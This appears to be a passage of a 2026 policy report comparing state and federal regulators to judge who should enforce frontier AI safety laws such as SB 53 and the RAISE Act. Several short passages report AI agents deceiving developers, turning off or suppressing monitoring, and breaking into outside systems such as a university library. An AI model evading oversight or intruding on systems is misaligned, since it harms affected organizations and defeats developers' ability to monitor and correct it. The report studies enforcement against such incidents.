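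Alison Morantz compared state and federal enforcement of workplace safety law in construction (Morantz, *Has Devolution Injured American Workers?*, 2009). She used records of inspections at larger construction firms from 1987 to 1993, a confidential government survey of injuries from 1987 to 1998, and a national count of deaths at work from 1992 to 1998. State inspectors typically cited fewer violations than federal inspectors and collected less money for each one. In a companion paper, *Construction Site Regulation and OSHA Decentralization*, she found that repeat inspections significantly reduced later violations only under federal enforcement.

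By those measures the federal inspectors were stricter and more effective. Workers under federal enforcement also had fewer reported nonfatal injuries, but significantly more of them died.

Morantz offered two explanations. Employers under federal enforcement may have hidden more of their nonfatal injuries, which would make their sites look safer than they were. An employer can leave a sprained back off a form much more easily than a death. Or federal inspectors may have been better at preventing nonfatal injuries, while state inspectors were better at preventing deaths. Morantz could not tell from her evidence which explanation was right.

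This is a weaker test than the bank rotation. States chose in the 1970s whether to run their own programs, and those that did may have differed from their neighbors in ways that also affect deaths on building sites. Few states have switched since, so researchers can rarely compare the same firms under both systems. But an earlier study also found lower death rates in states with their own programs.

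If a strict enforcer makes AI developers more reluctant to report incidents, as employers may have been with injuries, a fall in reports might look like an improvement in safety. Outsiders may never learn that a model deceived its developer during internal work, which is easier to conceal than a death on a building site.

### Attorneys general choose their cases

None of these three comparisons is about state attorneys general. Bank examiners and safety inspectors visit firms routinely and seldom face voters, while most attorneys general are elected and decide which companies to pursue.

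The most relevant research on attorneys general covers their use of broad laws against unfair and deceptive acts and practices (UDAP), the kind California is using against OpenAI. *Strategies of Public UDAP Enforcement* (Cox, Widman and Totten, 2018) examines how state and federal enforcers use their discretion under these laws. Enforcers had relied heavily on these laws after the financial crisis and won record payouts, and critics had attacked the enforcers without an account of what they did.

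Case records show whom each office sued and what it won, but it is hard to tell from them which office was stricter, because the FTC and the states choose their own targets. If the FTC pursued national companies while a state pursued local car dealers, the FTC's settlements would be larger even if the state was harder on each company relative to its size. The records also leave out companies that both offices investigated and decided not to sue.

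The balance between state and federal enforcement can also shift. Widman wrote in the abstract of a 2021 article, posted on a Public Citizen blog, that the first Trump administration had weakened federal enforcement and that many state enforcers had "rushed to fill the gap".

### Separating the level of government from its resources

These findings support the case for a federal agency, but an agency can be federal without being well resourced. A state office might be lenient because it answers to people who depend on the local industry, or because it has too few staff to notice violations. Moving enforcement to a federal agency would help with the first problem but could leave the second unsolved.

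The bank study is the better evidence that the level of government matters in itself. State examiners became more lenient as local unemployment rose, and a larger budget for the banking department would not have removed their reason to protect local jobs. Agarwal and colleagues also found no consistent link between the gap separating state and federal examiners and either the number of examiners per bank or the department's budget relative to the assets it supervised, though training and experience seemed to help.

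The adviser study points more toward resources. Most states did not increase their regulators' budgets when the new firms arrived, and complaints rose little in the states where budgets had grown the most. Charoenwong and colleagues said they could not tell whether state regulators did worse than the SEC because they had fewer resources or because they did less with them.

Federal regulators have not been uniformly strict either. Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency, for more lenient supervision. That office and the FDIC, also a federal agency, were at odds over Washington Mutual before it failed in 2008, in the largest bank failure in US history. A congressional investigation blamed the collapse largely on delayed action by the two agencies.

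Federal strictness also depends on who is president. In January 2026, the research group Good Jobs First found that federal enforcement of wage and workplace safety rules had dropped significantly during President Trump's second term, according to *One Year After Trump Vowed to Make America Great Again, Report Finds Workers Are Less Safe* (Khafagy, 2026). Repeating the construction study today might show a smaller gap between federal and state inspectors, or none.

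The federal regulators in these studies were also established agencies with trained staff, while the office in the July version of the FRONTIER Act would start with no budget of its own. Evidence that the SEC outperformed state securities regulators supports building a similar agency, but it gives little reason to expect much from an unfunded under secretary.

Congress could require states to show they are capable before it lets them share the work. It has done something similar in banking, investment advice and workplace safety. Federal bank regulators consider a state department's budget and accreditation before they accept its examinations in place of their own. Midsize advisers in New York stayed with the SEC because the state did not examine advisers, and those in Wyoming stayed because the state did not regulate them at all. OSHA can withdraw approval from a state program that is not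 "at least as effective" as the federal one.

Such conditions did not prevent the gaps the researchers found, and a hostile administration could use them to keep capable states out. They would still give Congress a way to respond when a state fails badly. After a fire at a North Carolina chicken plant killed 25 workers in 1991, OSHA shared enforcement with the state until it was satisfied that the state had corrected its program.

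### How far the findings carry over to AI

Researchers in all these fields could detect small differences because regulators oversaw thousands of firms. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, too few for anyone to detect an extra three complaints per thousand. One attorney general's view of one company could also matter more than any average, so a finding that the typical state banking department was lenient is little help in predicting how California Attorney General Rob Bonta will treat OpenAI.

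Routine inspections also made leniency visible, because every bank in the rotation received a new rating every year or so, even when nothing had gone wrong. No state official regularly examines frontier developers under California's SB 53, so if the attorney general ignores a late report, there may be no other assessment to compare with that decision. Illinois's annual audits, which start in 2028, could eventually provide one.

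Banking also has settled standards, which AI mostly lacks. Even so, state and federal examiners disagreed most about the quality of a bank's management, the part of the rating that left the most room for judgment. Enforcers would have at least as much room for judgment in deciding whether a developer has adequately limited catastrophic risk. This suggests that state and federal enforcers could differ more in AI than in banking, though it doesn't indicate which would be stricter.

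A late incident report would leave enforcers less room for judgment, because they have to establish when the developer learned of the incident and when it told the state. State and federal enforcers may still differ over whether to bring a case, but the facts in dispute would be dates. The evidence on local bias is therefore more relevant to judgments about whether a model is safe enough than to reporting deadlines.

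### Would California protect its AI companies?

California has some of the same reasons to be lenient that state bank examiners had. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters there, and the state taxes their employees' salaries and gains on company stock. State examiners were most lenient with large banks, and most of the duties under SB 53 apply to companies that are large by definition.

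The stakes in an ordinary SB 53 case are nonetheless small. A $1 million penalty would not make a company with more than $500 million in revenue close an office, so the attorney general would not have to choose between enforcing the law and protecting jobs. The decision would be harder if the state sought an order that delayed a major model or stopped a training run. An enforcer who answers to Californians might be most tempted to be lenient in such a case, and people in other states would have the most to lose.

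Bonta's suit against OpenAI is evidence against the idea that states simply protect local companies, since he asked for court-ordered changes to the company's practices as well as money. But he sued during an AI boom, whereas the bank examiners became more lenient when the local economy was doing badly. A better test would be whether a state enforcer sought such an order while the industry was laying people off and a developer warned that the order would eliminate thousands more jobs.

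Publicity may also lead states to enforce the law harder in famous cases than in routine ones. An attorney general can win votes by suing a well-known company after a scandal, while a bank examiner cannot win them by lowering a bank's rating. Few voters would hear about a late incident report, because California keeps those reports confidential. The state could therefore respond aggressively to the Hugging Face attack and still let minor violations pass, much as state examiners did with banks.

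State politics can also change California's enforcement abruptly. According to Morantz, Governor George Deukmejian moved to end the state's own workplace safety program in 1987, and its funding returned within two years. Federal OSHA could take over the work in the meantime. If a future attorney general lost interest in enforcing SB 53, no federal office could currently step in.

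## What staff, money and expertise change

In August 2025 California's Justice Department, which the state attorney general runs, told lawmakers that it needed eight more people in its Consumer Protection Section to enforce SB 53. They would be attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries. Including outside consultants, it expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first fiscal year and $2 million a year after that. It said it could not absorb the cost, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025).

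The department made that estimate for an earlier version of the bill, which gave it more work. In July 2025 the bill would have required the state attorney general to review incident reports, publish an annual summary of them, receive audit summaries starting in 2030 and update the definition of a large developer. Lawmakers then moved the incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services and dropped the audits. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, told colleagues that the attorney general would no longer have authority to issue regulations, according to a CalMatters transcript. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) still repeated the old estimate that September. The routine work therefore probably requires fewer than eight people now, but one contested investigation of a large developer could occupy all eight.

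The California Assembly's *2026-27 Assembly Democratic Budget Plan* backs the governor's proposed SB 53 funding for the Justice Department and the emergency office but gives no amounts. The governor proposed $1.3 billion and 6,093 positions for the whole Justice Department that year, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2026‑27 Budget* (2026), so eight people would be about one position in 760.

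Other requests suggest what the department thinks serious work costs. Eichelberger (2026) reported that in May 2026 the department asked for $4.1 million to hire 16 temporary staff for antitrust cases, because federal enforcers were bringing fewer such cases. The California Legislature published a much larger estimate, 28 positions and $7 million a year, for SB 69, which would have the department build up AI expertise for all its work. The SB 53 estimate covers enforcement of one statute, and its eight positions do not include a machine learning engineer. The department would presumably rely on its consultants for that expertise.

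California's SB 1047 would have created a dedicated body instead, a state Board of Frontier Models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. He objected in his veto message that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them.

### New York's two offices

New York has split the work between a team of lawyers and a regulator. State Attorney General Letitia James announced the lawyers' team, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, on November 17, 2026. The unit will lead her office's enforcement of the RAISE Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). James chose Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her Economic Justice Division, to run the unit.

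The New York attorney general's ASSET unit was still recruiting attorneys in late November. Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) describes it as apparently the first state enforcement team devoted solely to AI, but gives no headcount or budget. The unit's work will extend well beyond frontier developers to data privacy, digital scams and online safety. It will also enforce rules on companion chatbots and AI-generated performers in advertisements, draft policy proposals and advise investigators elsewhere in the office. With all these duties, a unit of ten lawyers might have only one or two available to work on the RAISE Act.

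The regulator is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) in the state's Department of Financial Services. It opened a registration portal on November 10, and large developers must register by January 1, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that, besides incident reports, large developers must send DIGIT summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and that DIGIT's current guidance requires these summaries quarterly. DIGIT can impose some penalties itself, for example when a developer fails to pay its assessment.

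Those assessments make DIGIT less dependent on the state budget. If DIGIT spent $5 million a year and ten developers split the bill equally, each would pay $500,000, at most 0.1 percent of its revenue. California usually funds regulators this way too. The Legislative Analyst's Office, the legislature's budget adviser, notes that the Department of Consumer Affairs covers its whole $757 million budget with fees on the professions it regulates. But California pays for SB 53 enforcement from its General Fund, and the office warned in February 2026 that deficits left no room in that fund for new ongoing commitments.

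Fees can also fall short. California's Bureau of Firearms was funded entirely by fees and other special funds until 2019, but its costs then outgrew them, and the governor's 2026-27 budget projected that taxpayers would cover two-thirds of those costs. New York's assessments should be more reliable because the law ties them to the cost of administering the act, whereas firearm fee revenue falls when people buy fewer guns.

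The assessments don't directly pay for the ASSET Unit's lawyers, though. DIGIT could spot a forty-day delay on the day the report arrived, but the delay might still lead to no enforcement action if the unit had no one free.

### The federal agencies

The FTC, much like a state attorney general's office, is a general enforcer that polices both competition and consumer deception. For fiscal year 2026, it asked Congress for about $384 million, down from about $426 million the year before, and planned for roughly 1,100 staff. California's Justice Department expected to spend $691 million on legal services alone in 2026-27. Much of that pays for defending state agencies and arguing criminal appeals, so the state does not have more consumer lawyers than the FTC. Still, Congress could not assume that the FTC would have more staff available for AI than California does.

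The federal government's model testers work at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, a tenth of what the June draft of the FRONTIER Act would have authorized each year. CAISI can test a model with the developer's consent but can't fine anyone. The FTC can issue subpoenas and sue, but there is no frontier AI statute for it to enforce. If Congress passed one, combining CAISI and the FTC would give the federal government a basic enforcement team.

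### One privacy law with two enforcers

California privacy law offers the best direct comparison between a general prosecutor and a dedicated agency. The California Consumer Privacy Act lets residents stop companies from selling their personal data. The state attorney general began enforcing it in July 2020. That November, voters created the California Privacy Protection Agency, with a five-member board and at least $10 million a year, adjusted for inflation. The agency gained the power to enforce the act in July 2023, and the attorney general kept the power to sue.

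The table covers penalty cases under the act that either enforcer had announced by the end of 2025. Some of the state attorney general's settlements also resolved claims under other laws.

| | State attorney general | California Privacy Protection Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent enforcing the act | Five and a half years | Two and a half years |
| Cases | Six: Sephora, DoorDash, Tilting Point, Healthline, Sling TV, Jam City | Three: Honda, Todd Snyder, Tractor Supply |
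| Cases per year | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Total penalties | About $5.6 million | About $2.3 million |
| Smallest and largest penalty | $375,000 and $1.55 million | About $345,000 and $1.35 million |
| Time to resolution, where the start is known | Sephora, 14 months from notice; Sling TV, 21 months from the start of a review of streaming services; DoorDash, 41 months from notice | Honda, 19 months from the start of a review of connected cars |
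| Main violations | Selling or sharing data without proper notice or a working way to opt out; misuse of children's and health data | Opt-out systems that did not work or demanded too much information; missing notices to job applicants |

On these figures, the agency did not clearly outperform the state attorney general. It brought cases at about the same rate, and its average penalty was slightly lower, at $776,000 against $926,000. With only nine cases in total, one more large settlement could substantially change either average. The state attorney general's next settlement, with Disney in February 2026, was for $2.75 million, more than any penalty in the table.

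Neither enforcer had used the act to penalize Google or Meta by the end of 2025. California's attorney general relied on general consumer protection law when he won $93 million from Google in 2023 over location tracking. The agency's guaranteed budget had not led it to take on the largest technology companies, which is what an AI agency would have to do from the start.

The agency's record looks better in routine cases. California requires data brokers, companies that trade in personal information about people they have no dealings with, to register every year. The agency took over the register from the state attorney general in January 2024. By November it had settled with two small firms that missed that year's deadline. Growbots agreed to pay $35,400 and UpLead $34,400, at $200 for each day of delay. The agency brought several more such cases over the following year. The attorney general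 had run the register for four years without announcing a comparable series of cases.

A late registration is the closest thing in privacy law to a late AI incident report. Such a case can be proved mostly from dates, involves small sums and brings little electoral benefit. Staff who work only on the register have a reason to pursue these cases, while a general office usually has more pressing work. It is hard to isolate the effect of dedicated staff by comparing enforcement before and after the register moved, because the legislature doubled the daily penalty at the same time.

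Other differences also affect the table. Until the end of 2022, the state attorney general had to give companies 30 days to correct a violation and avoid a penalty. Bonta said in July 2021 that three-quarters of the companies his office had notified corrected their violations in that time. The table includes none of these companies, although many changed their practices. The agency's shorter record includes the time it needed to recruit investigators and find its first cases.

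Each enforcer also considers the other when choosing cases. The state attorney general can ask the agency to set an investigation aside so that his office can take it over, and he cannot sue once the agency has ruled on the same violation. The agency's results therefore depend partly on which cases he leaves to it. Three of his six settlements came in the second half of 2025, after the agency had begun fining well-known companies. Competition with the agency may have sped up his office's work, or the office may simply have finished investigations it had started years earlier.

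An AI agency should not be expected to repeat the success with data brokers on a larger scale. Hundreds of brokers must register in California, but only a handful of companies are large frontier developers, and one competent official could check all their deadlines. To justify its cost, an AI agency would have to do the technical work of judging whether reports are complete and developers' tests are adequate, and the privacy cases offer little evidence about that work.

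### European regulators against very large companies

European regulators have more experience with very large technology companies. The newest is the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the office had 125 staff in late 2025, against a goal of 140. Only some of them work on enforcement, since the office also has units that promote AI research and socially useful AI. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for these developers wanted 200 people working on the act, including 100 in the AI safety unit alone.

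For comparison, the nonprofit METR employs 30 people for the narrower job of testing whether models can carry out dangerous tasks on their own. Gardhouse and colleagues also compared base pay for technical staff.

| Employer | Base pay for technical roles |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000 to $109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000 to $175,000 |
| METR | $200,000 to $340,000 |
| Leading AI companies' European offices | $241,000 to $422,000, with some roles above $724,000 |

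No government will match AI companies' pay, but the UK's AI Security Institute pays its senior technical staff more than the top rate at the EU's AI Office. Slow recruitment, internal paperwork and pressure to balance nationalities have also kept posts at the AI Office empty. The office has no clear source of the computing power needed to test large models, while the UK institute has priority access to national supercomputers.

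California would face the same problem. Its SB 53 estimate comes to $250,000 a position, which has to cover benefits and outside consultants as well as salaries. METR pays some research engineers more than that in salary alone.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission grew from about 30 staff in 2014 to roughly 250 a decade later. It leads most investigations of Meta, Google and TikTok under the EU's general privacy law, which took effect in 2018, because those companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. As it grew, it went from issuing no large fines to fining WhatsApp €225 million in 2021, Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 and TikTok €530 million in 2025. It could hardly have run investigations of that size with 30 people.

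But the extra staff did not make the commission quick or strict. The WhatsApp case took almost three years and the TikTok case more than three and a half, about as long as California's attorney general needed for DoorDash. The commission proposed fining WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million, and raised the figure only after the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, told it to. In the Meta case it had not wanted to impose a fine at all. By then it had enough investigators and had established the violations. More investigators would not have settled the remaining disagreement over how severely to punish a company that employs thousands of people in Dublin.

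The European Commission took nearly two years to reach its first decision under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million in December 2025 for misleading blue checkmarks, a poor public database of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. These were the simpler allegations, and the Commission was still investigating how X handled illegal content. The Commission had a specialist team for this work, funded by an annual fee on the largest platforms. An AI developer could release several new models in the time that case took.

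Meta and TikTok also challenged their fees. In September 2025 an EU court annulled them because the Commission had adopted its method for calculating them through the wrong legal procedure, but the court kept the fees in place while the Commission corrected the mistake. New York's developers could bring similar challenges to DIGIT's assessments if the rules behind them were made carelessly.

It is hard to say how much of the delay in the X case came from a shortage of staff, because the law was also new, the company resisted, and American officials had objected to European regulation of US platforms. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) reviewed 409 laws and policies on online misinformation from around the world and concluded that effectiveness depends on whether institutions can enforce the rules consistently, as well as on their formal powers.

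### Outside lawyers

State attorneys general often hire private law firms for big cases and pay them a share of whatever the state recovers. A small office that cannot hire a large permanent staff can gain dozens of experienced litigators this way without spending anything in advance. States did this against tobacco companies in the 1990s, and Texas did it in the privacy suit that Meta settled for $1.4 billion in 2024.

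California lets governments hire contingency-fee lawyers even in public nuisance cases, the kind Bonta has brought against OpenAI. In County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court (2010), the state's Supreme Court allowed local governments to use them against lead paint manufacturers, as long as government attorneys controlled important decisions such as whether to settle. The paint companies settled for $305 million in 2019, 19 years after the suit began, and few public offices could have kept their own lawyers on one case for that long.

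These outside law firms would be much less useful in enforcing the AI safety statutes. A firm that took 20 percent of a $1 million penalty would earn $200,000, which might not cover the expert witnesses in a contested case. It would earn no share from a court order to isolate test environments properly, or from checking for five years that the developer complies. Outside lawyers also arrive after someone has decided that there is a case, so the office's own staff still have to read the incident report and recognize that it is late or evasive.

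### Shared experts and task forces

Offices in a multistate investigation can share technical experts as well as lawyers. The ASSET Unit is supposed to provide technical help within James's office, but nothing prevents New York from lending its experts to other states.

States have difficulty paying for experts between cases. In November 2026, 42 state attorneys general settled with the lease-to-own company Acima for $183.5 million, according to Crowell & Moring. Nearly all of it was relief for customers. The states received $1.5 million, or about $36,000 each, which would not cover an engineer's salary for even half a year. States that wanted a permanent shared team of experts would probably have to pay annual dues for it.

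Joint task forces cost less but offer less, partly because they add no legal powers. Attorneys general Jeff Jackson of North Carolina and Derek Brown of Utah formed one with OpenAI, Microsoft and other developers to identify emerging problems and draw up basic safeguards, according to Advertising Law Updates' *NC and Utah AGs Launch AI Task Force*. Their staff can learn a good deal from engineers who build the models, but should not rely on those engineers to tell them whether OpenAI has broken the law.

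### Audits paid for by developers

Starting in 2028, annual audits will give Illinois the work of specialists it doesn't have to recruit or pay. New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would add annual outside audits and extend the law to any developer that has spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*.

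An audit could save months for an office like California's, because its consultants could focus on the two or three problems the auditor had found instead of reviewing every document the company produced.

An annual audit is a poor way to detect new problems quickly. If the auditor finished work in February 2028 and a model began deceiving its developer in March, the audit reports might not mention it until 2029. The state also needs someone who can recognize a superficial audit, particularly when the developer chose the auditor. The California Senate Judiciary Committee has considered a bill that would require AI auditors to enroll with a state agency and bar them from retaliating against employees who reported them. That would help the state discipline bad auditors, but the state would also have to staff the program.

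Together, these substitutes could replace most of a large litigation department and much of the routine checking, but not a small permanent staff who read reports as they come in, know enough to question a plausible explanation, and can tell outside lawyers and auditors what to look for. Eight people might be enough if two or three had built or tested large models. If all eight were generalists, they would mostly repeat what the consultants told them.

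### New Mexico's proposed monitor

New Mexico may put such a group inside its attorney general's office. In fall 2026, Attorney General Raúl Torrez and Rep. Linda Serrato, a Democrat, announced a bill for the legislative session that starts in January 2027. It would create an Office of Online Safety Monitor within the state's Department of Justice, which Torrez runs, according to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general and state lawmaker announce push to rein in*. The monitor would work for the official who can sue, so New Mexico would avoid the gap between DIGIT and the ASSET Unit.

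The sponsors were reacting to an incident in May 2026, when an OpenAI system tried to break into the University of New Mexico's digital library. The university and Torrez's office learned of it four months later from a New York Times article. The bill would give developers 24 hours to report a loss of control like that one. It would also require data centers in the state to report unusual activity by their AI customers, giving the monitor a source of information that developers do not control.

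The office would have a harder job than its counterparts in the larger states of California, New York and Illinois. Large AI companies would have to submit a risk assessment 30 days before they began training a frontier model. To use the assessment, the monitor's staff would have to judge within those 30 days the dangers of a model that did not yet exist, and Torrez would need a legal basis for acting on their doubts. Torrez and Serrato consulted experts at Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley, about the bill, but those experts may not be free to read an assessment before every training run.

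New Mexico could collect penalties and recover what it spent responding to an incident, but this money would arrive only after something had gone wrong, and there would be less of it if the monitoring office did its job well. The state has about two million people and no large frontier developer of its own, so its legislature would have to fund the office from general taxes or charge developers for it, as New York does.

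## How enforcers have used their discretion in technology law

Even a well-staffed enforcer can wait, settle on lenient terms or choose an easier target. The FTC has made such choices about large technology companies for years, under orders that work much like a frontier AI framework. In both cases, the company promises to follow a written program, and the government can penalize it for breaking that promise.

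### The FTC and Facebook

In November 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of deceiving its users in eight ways. For example, users could choose to share information only with friends, but apps that their friends installed could collect it anyway. Facebook settled without admitting the allegations, and the settlement order became final in August 2012. The company had to get users' express consent before sharing their data more widely than their settings allowed, run a privacy program, and have an outside assessor check the program every two years for 20 years.

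Facebook paid no fine in its settlement with the FTC, because the agency ordinarily can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice. It can seek a penalty only after the company breaks an order. Commissioner J. Thomas Rosch voted against the settlement because he objected to letting Facebook deny the allegations and doubted that the order clearly covered deceptive data sharing by apps on Facebook.

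The next scandal began in 2014, when a researcher named Aleksandr Kogan used a personality quiz app to collect data about the people who took the quiz and their friends. He passed the data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. About 270,000 people installed the app, and Facebook later estimated that it might have exposed the data of up to 87 million. The Guardian reported the transfer in December 2015. Facebook asked for the data to be deleted but did not notify the FTC. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, told senators in 2018 that the company had considered the matter closed.

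PwC, the accounting firm that Facebook had hired as its outside assessor, reviewed the period from February 2015 to February 2017 and concluded that the company's privacy controls were working effectively.

The FTC could have learned about Cambridge Analytica from a national newspaper story in December 2015, without being told by Facebook or PwC, and it already had the power to investigate. But it announced no investigation until March 26, 2018, nine days after The New York Times and The Observer published a former Cambridge Analytica employee's account, which turned the matter into a worldwide scandal.

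The FTC's internal deliberations are confidential, so outsiders can only partly explain the delay. The agency had only about 40 people working on privacy and data security in 2019, and only two of the five seats on the commission were filled for more than a year before the scandal. It may also have trusted the outside assessments. These reasons don't fully explain the delay, because a letter asking Facebook about the Guardian's report would have taken very little work.

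After investigating, the FTC alleged much more than the Cambridge Analytica transfer. Facebook had announced in 2014 that it would stop apps from collecting data about users' friends, but it let some developers continue until June 2018. It had also used phone numbers that people supplied for account security to target ads. In July 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion, more than 200 times what Google had paid in 2012 for violating its own FTC order.

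The commissioners approved the settlement by three votes to two. The three Republicans argued that a trial would take years and might win less money, and that a judge was unlikely to order the changes that Facebook had accepted. These included an independent privacy committee on its board and regular personal certifications from Zuckerberg that the company was complying.

The two Democrats dissented. Rohit Chopra objected that the order left Facebook free to keep collecting and using data much as before, and that it protected executives from liability although the agency had not properly investigated their role. Rebecca Slaughter would have sued both the company and Zuckerberg. She also objected to releasing Facebook from the government's claims over any earlier violations of the 2012 order, including ones the government had not discovered.

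The majority was probably right that a court would have awarded less money. The dissenters had the better argument about the release, because the FTC gave up claims whose value it could not know. A federal judge approved the settlement in April 2020. He called the alleged conduct "stunning" but largely deferred to the government on the terms.

### Google and the Safari browser

The FTC acted much faster against Google. In 2010 Google launched Buzz, a social network that could reveal whom people emailed most. It settled with the FTC in 2011, accepting a 20-year order that barred it from misrepresenting how it handled users' data. In February 2012 Jonathan Mayer, a researcher at Stanford, showed that Google was getting around a privacy setting in Apple's Safari browser to track people for advertising. Google had told Safari users that the browser's default settings would prevent this tracking.

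By August Google had agreed to pay $22.5 million, then the largest penalty the FTC had obtained for a violation of one of its orders. The penalty equaled about five hours of Google's 2011 revenue. Rosch dissented again, because the settlement let Google deny liability for breaking an order it had signed less than a year earlier. In 2013 Google agreed to pay $17 million to settle with 37 states and the District of Columbia over the same conduct.

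Mayer had done much of the FTC's technical work by publishing evidence that anyone with a browser could check. Google's statement to Safari users was also specific and false. The FTC would have needed Facebook's internal records to understand what the company had done about Cambridge Analytica. AI enforcers will more often face cases like Facebook's, because outsiders cannot examine a model that a developer is testing on its own network.

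The agency declined to act on another complaint about Google that winter. The Electronic Privacy Information Center argued that Google's plan to combine user data from its services would break the 2011 order, and sued to make the FTC enforce the order. A federal judge dismissed the case in February 2012, ruling that under Heckler v. Chaney the court could not review the FTC's choice. The judge did not decide whether Google's plan was lawful.

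### Biometric privacy in Texas and Illinois

Texas and Illinois have similar laws that require companies to get people's consent before collecting biometric data, such as fingerprints and facial measurements. Only the attorney general can enforce the Texas law, while the Illinois law lets individuals sue over violations.

| | Texas | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the law | 2009 | 2008 |
| Who can sue | State attorney general | People whose data a company mishandled |
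| Amount per violation | Up to $25,000 | $1,000 if negligent; $5,000 if reckless or intentional |
| First suit against Facebook | February 2022 | April 2015 |
| Facebook settlement | $1.4 billion, in 2024 | $650 million, approved in 2021 |
| Settlement per state resident | About $45 | About $51 |
| Who received the money | The state | About 1.6 million people who filed claims, and their lawyers |

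Facebook (now Meta) paid about the same amount per resident in Illinois and Texas, but people in Illinois sued almost seven years before Texas did. Their suit was over a feature that recognized faces in photographs and suggested whom to tag. Facebook shut the feature down in November 2021 and promised to delete the face data of more than a billion people, and Texas sued three months later.

The Texas attorney general's office never publicly explained why it had brought no major case in 13 years. When Attorney General Ken Paxton sued in 2022, the Illinois settlement had already shown that such a case could win a great deal of money, and he was two weeks from a contested Republican primary. Either could explain the timing, and so could the years his office may have needed to build the case. Paxton sued Google under the same law that October, and in 2025 Google paid Texas $1.375 billion to settle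 several privacy claims.

Illinois has had far more cases. Few people sued before 2015, but filings rose sharply after the state's Supreme Court ruled in Rosenbach v. Six Flags (2019) that a person could sue without showing injury beyond the violation itself. Plaintiffs have since filed well over a thousand cases. Most are against employers whose workers clocked in with a fingerprint or hand scan, and many of these defendants are not the technology companies that worried privacy advocates.

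The sums owed under Illinois's biometric privacy law can be out of proportion to the harm. In Cothron v. White Castle (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a company violated the law every time it scanned a worker's finger without proper consent. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion for about 9,500 workers, although it later settled for $9.4 million. In 2024 legislators limited each person to one recovery for repeated scans. Lawyers also take a substantial share of the settlements, including $97.5 million in the Facebook case.

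Private suits changed what companies offered. In a 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups, Clearview AI agreed to stop selling access to its database of faces to most private companies nationwide. The Texas law also had some effect, even when the state had not brought a major case under it. In 2018 Google withheld from users in Illinois and Texas an app feature that matched selfies with paintings, presumably because it worried about liability in both states.

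The comparison supports letting a second party sue when the first may do nothing. It is weaker support for doing so in AI incident reporting, because a worker knows when a machine scans her finger, but few people would learn that a report was late or be able to show that the delay affected them. Another state's attorney general with access to the report would be a more practical second enforcer.

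### California's record under SB 53

By early December 2026, eleven months after SB 53 took effect, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had announced no penalty case, settlement or finding under the law. His office had received at least one detailed public allegation, the Midas Project's February complaint about OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI had classified GPT-5.3-Codex as "high" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the safety plan that SB 53 requires it to follow. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring extra safeguards for any such model, to prevent it from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex could not. But it conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, according to *OpenAI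 disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

An enforcer would first have to decide whose reading was right. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, found the framework unambiguous. If OpenAI's reading prevailed, the state would also have to show that the model could work independently for long enough to require the safeguards. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule this out, because an earlier, less advanced model had already achieved the world's best results in tests of autonomous work. OpenAI relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability.

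The case was plausible but difficult for an office whose SB 53 staffing request included no machine learning engineer, and it would have produced only a small penalty. But Bonta could have asked OpenAI for its test results and published a short explanation of how he interpreted the framework. Every developer would then have known whether an ambiguous promise counted in its favor. His office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. It has said nothing in the ten months since, so it may still be investigating, may have closed the file, or may never have examined the complaint closely.

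A later disclosure looks more like an incident that developers must report. In early October OpenAI revealed that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring, the Associated Press reported. If the agents were doing ordinary work, SB 53's exception for tests would not apply, though the state would still have to show deception and a materially higher catastrophic risk. The public cannot tell whether OpenAI reported this to the Office of Emergency Services, because those reports are confidential.

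Large developers also had to send summaries of the risks from their internal use of models to the emergency office, normally every three months, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The state may therefore know much more about OpenAI's monitoring problems than it has made public. Bonta would have to ask the office for the summaries.

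Some of the inactivity may reflect how new SB 53 is. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, treats several basic choices about the law as still open in November 2026, including how detailed a safety framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. A prosecutor might reasonably wait for these questions to be settled before bringing a case, although a case would also be one way to settle them.

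### State responses to the 2026 agent intrusions

State attorneys general moved faster when OpenAI's agents broke into other organizations' systems, though mostly under older laws. By early December, no court or agency had found that OpenAI broke the law in any of the matters below.

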